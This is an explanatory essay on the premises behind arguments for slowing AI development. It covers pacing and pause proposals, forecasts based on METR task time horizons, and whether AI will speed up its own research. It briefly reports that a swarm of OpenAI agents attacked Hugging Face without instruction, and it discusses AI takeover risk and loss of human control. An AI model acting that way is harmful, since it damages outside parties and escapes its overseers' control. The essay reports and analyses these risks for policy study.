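# The empirical premises of arguments for slowing AI development

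## The argument for slowing AI and the premises it rests on

Since the early 2020s, a growing number of researchers and campaigners, joined by 2026 by the heads of several AI companies, have argued that AI should be developed more slowly than the companies are able to develop it. They worry about powerful AI, meaning AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as human experts. Their argument depends partly on values but mostly on empirical claims: when powerful AI may come, how dangerous it is to build it at full speed, whether anyone's efforts can change the date, whether added time makes the result safer, and whether rivals would do the work that others delay. People who want faster progress dispute all of these claims.

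The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work of surpassing them. Companies advance it with compute (chips and the calculations they perform) and with research into methods that get more out of each chip. Training compute has been a key driver of progress, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Training usually begins with pretraining, in which a program runs an enormous body of text through a network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts the text well. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens the behavior that scored well.

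The Tribune's *No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise* reported a post in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls AI models "grown more than designed". Engineers cannot tell how a model will behave from a design document. Safety research aims to find out how a model will behave and to change that behavior. It includes alignment (getting a system to try to do the right thing by human standards), interpretability (working out what happens inside it), tests for dangerous abilities, and monitoring of models in use.

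### How the demand grew

Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts made an early public case for slowing AI in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She observed that people who feared extinction from AI readily agreed not to speed it up, yet treated actively slowing it as close to taboo. Her definition of slowing included reducing the general speed of progress, shifting effort away from the work that leads most directly to danger, and halting particular kinds of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. She also collected the objections she kept hearing, which were that slowing would let reckless developers win the race, that coordination was hopeless, that fast progress might be smoother and so safer, and that advanced AI would reduce other risks. To show that people can hold back a valuable technology, she listed cases where they had done so out of caution or ethics,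 including human cloning, nuclear energy and trials of strep A vaccines, which the US drug regulator banned from the 1970s to the 2000s. Her examples show that restraint happens, sometimes without a treaty, but they are weaker evidence about a race among a few companies that are months apart in their progress and expect enormous profits.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. More than 1,100 people signed early on, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human experts. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* lists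 two conditions for lifting the prohibition, a broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable and strong public support.

The companies' own staff entered the debate on 28 July 2026 with the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI systems building their successors. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the* that the signatories did not ask anyone to change speed yet.

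Two of them did so in September. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" and urged governments to make international coordination a top priority. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting his company, Anthropic, and its competitors to slow down: AI had begun to speed up AI development, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone instructing them to. He proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access in every frontier company, common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

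On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in detail:

- Companies would assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release.
- Government bodies or licensed third parties would test and audit the models, with power to block release, training or internal use.
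- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a markedly stronger model to improve the next generation.
- Safety standards would rise with capability, and regulators could stop the training or use of a model that fell short.

### Five demands

Commentators often treat these different demands as the same. The mildest is that people should avoid speeding up the arrival of powerful AI, for instance by declining to work on it or fund it.

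Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the frontier advances, without necessarily stopping it. Daniel Eth, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not strapping a rocket engine to the car. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found the word vague and proposed a conditional version. The government would name in advance the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks. Once a company reached that threshold, incentives would push it to shift chips and staff towards spreading existing AI or making further automation safer. Musk endorsed Amodei's first essay but added, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would delay releases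 without slowing the frontier inside the companies, which suggests how broadly people can interpret pacing.

A pause is a temporary stop to improving the most capable systems. Some people want it to last for a fixed time, as the signatories of the 2023 letter did. Others want it to last until a condition is met. In August 2026, for example, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote a letter, which Mowshowitz reprints, telling the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to honour their earlier promises to stop if they could not control their models. OpenAI had promised to halt until strong safeguards were in place.

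A ban has no planned end. Strictly, the October 2025 statement calls for a pause of unknown length on one class of system, because it sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition. It is often mistaken for a ban because it uses the word "prohibition".

### Four ways to pace a company

In the week after the July letter, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*. The post describes four options for pacing AI development through US regulation, ordered from the simplest to the hardest to carry out well.

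The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models a company uses only internally. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use all their compute to run finished models for outside customers, which would leave none for training. The group regards this as a stopgap.

A longer-lasting option sets minimum shares of compute, perhaps 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, and leaves the remaining 5 percent free for improving capabilities. Because a regulator can hardly tell safety research from capability research, auditors would instead check that the company publishes the code and results of its safety work. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would then have to publish it, which would help its competitors. Too much openness could make the safety work less relevant to real products, so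 the group would start the safety share at about 5 percent and raise it once the arrangement worked.

Alternatively, the government could require a lag, so that companies may use a model in research to build new ones only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is a much shorter lag of the same kind, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. The group would choose either the lag or the compute shares.

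The group's preferred option in principle is a cap on risk. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger of each company's operations, and the company would have to stay below, for example, a 1 percent existential risk per month. That number comes from a worked example in which full speed carries a 75 percent chance of AI takeover. The group calls the threshold enormously high, since US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Unlike fixed shares of compute, a cap would let a company go faster when it had good evidence of safety. But it relies on the assessors being right about a kind of event that nobody has observed, and a malicious government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked.

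### The premises

IFP found three claims behind the July letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good response. It judged that the evidence supports rapid movement towards automation, while the claims about risk and pacing rest more on qualitative argument. Whether pacing is a good response is really several questions, which can have different answers. Spelled out, the argument has nine premises:

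1. Timing: powerful AI may arrive soon enough for decisions made now to matter.
2. Feedback: AI will speed up its own development, so that the last stretch passes faster than people can respond.
3. Danger: at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is high enough to justify a real sacrifice.
4. Effort: adding or removing research effort, money or compute moves the arrival date.
5. Persistence: progress held back now does not return as a jump when the limit goes.
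6. Safety: people can use extra time to lower the danger.
7. Cost: what people lose by waiting is worth less than the safety they gain.
8. Placement: the delay falls in a period when a month of it does much good.
9. Competition: rivals at home and abroad do not cancel the gain.

No demand depends equally on all nine premises. "Partly" in the table means that only some versions of the demand depend on the premise, or that the demand depends only on a weak form of it.

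| Premise | Do not accelerate | Pace | Pause for a fixed time | Pause until a condition | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | no | partly | yes | yes | no |
| Feedback | no | partly | no | no | no |
| Danger | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Effort | yes | yes | partly | partly | no |
| Persistence | yes | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Safety | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cost | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
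| Placement | no | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Competition | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A researcher who turns down a job at a frontier company to slow AI development has to believe that the work is dangerous, that her absence causes a small but lasting delay, and that the delay does more good than harm. She doesn't have to believe that powerful AI is near or that rivals will hold back. The case for a global pause requires much more, including some way to stop training anywhere in the world. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes creating one by restricting access to compute.

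The value of a fixed-length pause depends heavily on when it happens, because it ends on schedule whether or not anything has become safer. This is roughly Amodei's complaint about the 2023 letter. He thinks the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, so the extra months would have been wasted, whereas "an extra year or two" now could greatly reduce the risk. The ban has the fewest entries in the table, but it is not the most modest demand. Its supporters do not need the safety premise, because their case does not require that extra time will help, but they must believe that the danger outweighs everything AI could offer and that every rival will comply permanently.

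The case for slowing AI can also rest on dangers short of extinction. *We Should Slow Down*, a researcher's blog post, bases it on the strain that very rapid change would put on fragile social institutions.

### Who disputes which premise

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the expectation of rapid change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by AI Snake Oil, they predict that AI's economic and social effects will take decades. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

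The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen denies the danger and argues that slowing AI kills people it would have saved. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, also argues that slowing AI would do harm, above all to people alive today who would die before the medical benefits arrived, a trade-off that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has modeled formally. The founders of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI with the aim of automating work, also dispute the effort premise. They contend that individual choices barely alter the course of technology.

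Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, worries about a different drawback. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reposted his reply to Amodei's second essay. He objects that nobody has a plan for restraining the regulators, and that rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies.

The US administration mainly targets the competition premise. President Trump answered Amodei's September proposal with "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, while Beijing dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Washington has nonetheless taken steps towards an AI incident hotline with China. Many supporters of pacing share some of the administration's worry about competition. The July signatories acknowledged that a lab easing off alone would lose too much ground to its rivals,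 according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagrees, arguing that the situation has become dangerous enough for a lab to stop alone, and that this would make it easier for others to follow.

Amodei opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, he values its benefits, and he believes that careful companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him whether he would favour an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party. The question is fair because such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states, so he could defend his opposition only with his views on AI's benefits and safety.

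Many of these policy disagreements stem from disagreements about how fast AI will improve. People who expect AI research to automate itself within a few years worry most about runaway progress, which people who expect steady improvement see little reason to guard against. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed the July letter, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Scott Alexander makes the same point in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), writing that if Andreessen hopes for a cancer cure by 2050, the slowed path would deliver one by 2035. His dates are illustrative and assume the feedback premise. Alexander concedes that if AI is only on course for a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything.

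People who disagree in this way can still support the same policy. A nine-month lag would barely affect a company whose models contribute little to research, but it would severely constrain the company if its models came to do most of that research. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that people who doubt runaway self-improvement could accept the lag, since it would change very little if their forecast is right.

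## How soon powerful AI may arrive, and why the date matters

The timing premise is that powerful AI may arrive before governments have rules that can handle it and before safety researchers know how to control it. An early date therefore supports the premise only if preparation is slow. In November 2026, several prominent forecasters brought their dates forward to 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, who sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very many people or someone will overthrow the government. The magazine calls that view an outlier. Even most people who fear extinction from AI expect such dangers to be a few years away. In large surveys of experts, the central estimates for powerful AI are still around the middle of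 the century.

### A yardstick in human hours

Many arguments for an early date start from a measure developed by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the "50%-task-completion time horizon", which expresses an AI system's ability as the time a skilled person needs for the tasks the system can do.

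METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which a few very slow runs distort less than they would an ordinary average. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that can act in many steps, then attempts each task six times. Finally METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, a step that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. One way to write the curve is

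P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the human time for a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve stands at 80 percent. With β at 0.6, for example, it is about a fifth of h.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and an agent usually finishes several times faster. An agent with a two-hour horizon has even odds on average across two-hour tasks, but its odds vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

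The newsletter Understanding AI notes that GPT-2, released in 2019, could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds. OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in 2025. In May 2026, METR reported 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model that solves nearly everything in a test would get much the same score whether it was slightly or vastly better than the test requires.

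On 20 November, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). This update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Faisal took these figures from The Information, a news outlet, so they deserve less weight than METR's own tables.

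Estimates of the doubling time depend on which models are included in the fit. METR's original figure was seven months for the period since 2019, though METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted that it might have fallen to four months in 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models in January on a larger set of tasks, and the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* used the revised numbers to put the doubling time for recent models at 3.5 months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold on the seven-month trend.

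These figures are less exact than they look. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the error bars for GPT-4 and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a plainly better model released 15 months later, overlap substantially. The horizon shows a trend over years but is too imprecise to show whether progress sped up last quarter.

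A subtler problem is the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means some of the earlier growth was easier to achieve than it looked. The finding does little to explain away the growth since o3, because o3 was already well past that range.

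### From hours to dates

A month-long task here means one that takes a person 160 hours, or four 40-hour weeks. A model's horizon has to grow tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, to reach that length from 16 hours in April 2026. The table gives the result for both doubling times and repeats the calculation at 80 percent reliability, where Mythos Preview had a horizon of about four hours.

| Chance of success | Horizon in April 2026 | 160 hours, doubling every 4 months | 160 hours, doubling every 7 months |
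|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 16 hours | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| 80 percent | 4 hours | January 2028 | May 2029 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date by 10 to 16 months, and requiring 80 percent reliability moves it by another 8 to 14 months. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows from 16 hours to 40 hours by September 2026, the month Astra was released. If The Information's figure of a work week for Astra is right, the horizon has matched that projection so far. But the 16-hour starting point was a lower bound and came from an older set of tasks, so the match may be partly luck.

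All these dates assume that the trend continues and that "160 hours" is still a meaningful measurement on this scale. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR employee, suggests that the second assumption may start to fail once tasks take several weeks of full-time work.

The dates also refer to self-contained software tasks with clear success criteria, which make up a small part of intellectual work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Forecasting powerful AI from these horizons also requires deciding how long a horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo (2026), who directs the AI Futures Project, lowered the 80 percent horizon he required for automated coding from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a four-month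 doubling time, that change makes the forecast date about six months earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding.

### What each forecast is a forecast of

The AI Futures Project now focuses on two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists once a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a somewhat higher bar than powerful AI as defined here. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the first milestone in 2027, if nobody substantially and deliberately slows development.

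The forecasters' biggest single reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The forecasters also extrapolated using several methods, which gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be, because several of them use data from Anthropic or staff members' reports about their own productivity.

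Other forecasters have asked about different events. Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, has one question about "weakly general" AI, which must pass language and maths tests and learn an old video game. Another, about the first general AI system, adds harder requirements, including assembling a complicated model car. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts when most of them will agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

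| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 |
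| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI above the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Median 2116 |

The wording of a question can greatly change the forecast. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, yet the researchers' median dates for the two in the AI Impacts survey are almost 70 years apart. On Metaculus, the forecast date is four years later when the question adds robotics and other requirements.

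Definitions account for only part of the spread, though. The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute both ask about AI that beats strong professionals at nearly all cognitive work. The institute's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would recognise such AI before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050, which implies roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. Lifland and his colleagues give similar odds for the end of 2027. The institute's wording is strict, since a single occupation that AI hadn't mastered would delay the date, but that can hardly explain a 20-year gap. The forecasters also disagree about what will happen, and largely about whether AI research will speed itself up.

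### How earlier forecasts fared

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. At the time, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the date earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and from early 2032 to mid-2030 for his colleague Eli Lifland. The group's forecast changed little in August and returned to 2027 in November.

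So within 20 months the same people, working carefully and in public, revised their dates by years in both directions. They also report that in August even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, implied less than a 4 percent chance of the speed-up they now infer from METR's report. This is probably both a sign that progress has exceeded even high expectations and a reason to distrust the November forecast, whose date could also be wrong by years.

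Other forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of little more than two hours. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* says its author's earlier forecast was too cautious, and guesses that the horizon will pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. Experts who expected later dates have also had to revise their forecasts. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

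### The case for a slower arrival

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that the benchmarks are rising but denies that they describe real work. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks their own staff give to AI. He calculates that, at 80 percent reliability, the models manage tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the models' favour for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

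Part of the 33-fold gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while an expert who knows the project may need only a tenth of the time. Dividing by ten still leaves a factor of three or four, which fits the view that real tasks are messier than test tasks. If horizons double every four months, the full gap closes in about 20 months, so on its own it would only postpone the dates. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

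OpenAI's figures suggest faster progress at lower reliability. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 percent. By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. This is compatible with Naam's slow growth at 80 percent reliability if models are learning to do harder tasks some of the time faster than they are learning to do easy tasks every time. Results also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

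Work that requires judgement is harder still. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad, which is easy to provide in coding and mathematics but difficult for tasks like choosing a research direction. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees. These results are direct evidence against the claim that powerful AI already exists or is a few months off. They are weaker evidence about 2028, because earlier models failed at many tasks that later models did easily.

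Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of AI methods from the products people build with them, and both from adoption, which moves at the speed at which people and organisations change. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread just as slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Their argument does not depend on any particular test result. Their later work with colleagues has concentrated on reliability, and in early 2026 they reported that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in consistency and robustness. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the more creative tests.

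The history is good evidence about when AI will change the economy. It is weaker evidence about when a company will build powerful AI, because a developer can use a model internally long before hospitals or law firms adopt it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could do so without anyone adopting them first. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that such a system still needs access to the world to do great harm, and that people can limit this access. A reader who accepts that adoption is slow therefore has a reason to expect modest economic change in 2028, but still has to judge separately how much damage a powerful system could do before most people have used it.

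### From a date to a policy

Lifland and his colleagues conclude that, if they are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, companies urgently need to stop advancing the frontier or at least slow down a great deal. This recommendation depends on the danger and safety premises as well as on their forecast. Someone who shares their date but believes that AI will be easy to control, or that the country that builds powerful AI first will be safest, could reasonably conclude that development should speed up.

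The shorter the timeline, the more a given delay adds to the time left for preparation, proportionally. If powerful AI is 18 months away, a six-month delay adds a third, and if it is 24 years away, the same delay adds 2 percent. A short timeline also rules out slow remedies unless a quicker measure comes first. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate can't help if powerful AI is 18 months away, unless something else delays it until the treaty is ready. This is why the group proposes an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards. People who expect powerful AI soon tend to favour blunt measures, partly because nothing better would be ready in time.

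Someone whose median forecast for powerful AI is 2050 may still see a real chance that it arrives much sooner. In AI Impacts' survey, the researchers' aggregate forecast gave a 50 percent chance of machines that can do every task by 2047 and a 10 percent chance by 2027. A person with those beliefs can think that powerful AI is decades away and still want protection against the one-in-ten case, much as homeowners insure against fires they do not expect.

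Even if she were certain of 2050, a single year could still matter. Bringing the date forward to 2049 removes a year of preparation, and the harm depends on how useful that year would have been. If researchers can make steady progress on safety long before powerful AI exists, most of the work may be done by 2049, and losing the year does little harm. If they learn mainly from systems close to the dangerous ones, as Amodei's complaint about the 2023 letter suggests, they will learn little in the early decades, and the speed of development just before powerful AI arrives matters most, whenever that is. Her late date might also give her a reason to favour acceleration, since a longer wait adds to the deaths that worry Barnett.

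A median forecast of 2050 for powerful AI is compatible with opposing acceleration, but it gives little support for an emergency pause this winter. A pause of fixed length would probably end decades before it could help, and its supporters would have used up political goodwill they might need later.

Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thinks it is clearly a mistake to rule out a meaningful chance of superintelligence that year, but worries that some people now expect it. He concludes that a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events will come after 2027, and also if it would fail, with no fallback, if they do. Rules that take effect at a stated level of capability come closer to meeting both requirements than rules with a start date, since they would apply early if AI improves fast and stay inactive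 if it doesn't. Such rules depend on measuring capability rather than forecasting it, but in May the best-known measure stopped giving reliable readings at 16 hours, and Anthropic still holds the strongest evidence behind November's forecasts.

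## Whether AI will speed up its own development

People who expect powerful AI in 2027 and people who expect it around 2050 disagree largely about a feedback loop in which AI companies use their models to do AI research, and the research produces better models. The feedback premise is that this loop could make progress too fast for people to oversee, so any limit has to be in place before the loop takes hold. Anthropic warned in June that self-improving AI could raise the risk of humans losing control of the technology, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. IFP gives the example of Claude Mythos, whose release brought a marked jump in frontier models' cybersecurity abilities. In the most concerning scenarios, automated research would bring jumps of that size every week or every day, and safety teams and defenders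 would have hardly any time to study one model before the next arrived.

A limit that applies only once AI does all the research could come too late. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

### One name for three claims

The loop in which AI speeds up its own development is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and that an intelligence explosion would then certainly follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through many AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centers, as long as the improvements from one round help produce the next. It does not require one program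 to rewrite its own code.

Writers now use the term for quite different things. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses it for AI that helps people write code, which he agrees already exists. In *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Woodhouse says that Anthropic has largely met its own definition, because the company's progress may be twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid the term and study "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if an AI company adds no staff or chips.

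The prediction that AI will speed up its own development combines three claims: that AI does more of the research, that progress speeds up as a result, and that the speed-up sustains itself. Each can be true without the next. AI could write all of a company's code without speeding up progress if something other than coding limited the pace. The pace of progress could also double for a year and then slow again as improvements became harder to find. IFP accepts that even full automation might only maintain the current trend.

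### When the loop sustains itself

Improvements usually become harder to find as a field matures. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort was rising and research productivity was falling across a range of industries. AI progress will therefore speed itself up only if each gain in capability raises research output enough to more than offset the added difficulty of finding the next gain.

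Suppose a company takes six months to double the efficiency of its training methods, and each further doubling needs twice as much research as the last. If the better AI from each doubling triples the company's research output, the second doubling takes four months, the third less than three and the fourth less than two. At that rate, any number of doublings would fit into 18 months, although physical limits would intervene long before that. If the better AI raises research output by only half each time, the second doubling takes eight months and the third almost eleven. The AI speeds up research in both cases, but in the second case the amount of research needed grows faster than the company's output.

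Cunningham and colleagues express the condition with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. In simplified notation, the loop sustains itself when

r × u × c > 1

Here c is how strongly AI capability responds to more efficient training methods, u is how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and r is how strongly efficiency responds, in the long run, to more research effort. A 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability, which raises research effort, which raises efficiency again by c × u × r percent. If this product is greater than 1, the gains grow with each round.

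In another loop, better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data, which are used to make the models better still. This loop could sustain a speed-up that the research loop could not sustain alone, but the economists expect it to work more slowly.

### If coding became free

A researcher might spend five days of a ten-day project writing code and the other five waiting for experiments to finish on the company's chips. If AI made coding instant, the project would take five days, and no further improvement in coding could shorten it. Going any faster would require more chips or a way to learn as much from fewer experiments.

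Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic says it has already run into an example, because human code review became the constraint once Claude was writing so much of the code. A company can hand code review to AI too, if it trusts the result, whereas more chips require factories and electricity. Experiments use most of the chips that AI companies devote to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs.

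How much chips limit AI progress depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. An AI that spots a bug before a run starts, or designs a small test that answers the same question as a large one, also reduces the time spent waiting for experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far labor can replace compute in AI research, using changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive. An economics paper they wrote with others suggests that companies could randomly give some teams more staff and others more chips. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

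Chips may also limit progress because some new methods apparently help mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the efficiency of pretraining has improved about 2.5-fold a year in the largest models but only 1.5-fold in small ones. If training runs stopped growing, even a brilliant automated researcher might therefore make much smaller efficiency gains.

### How much of the research AI does

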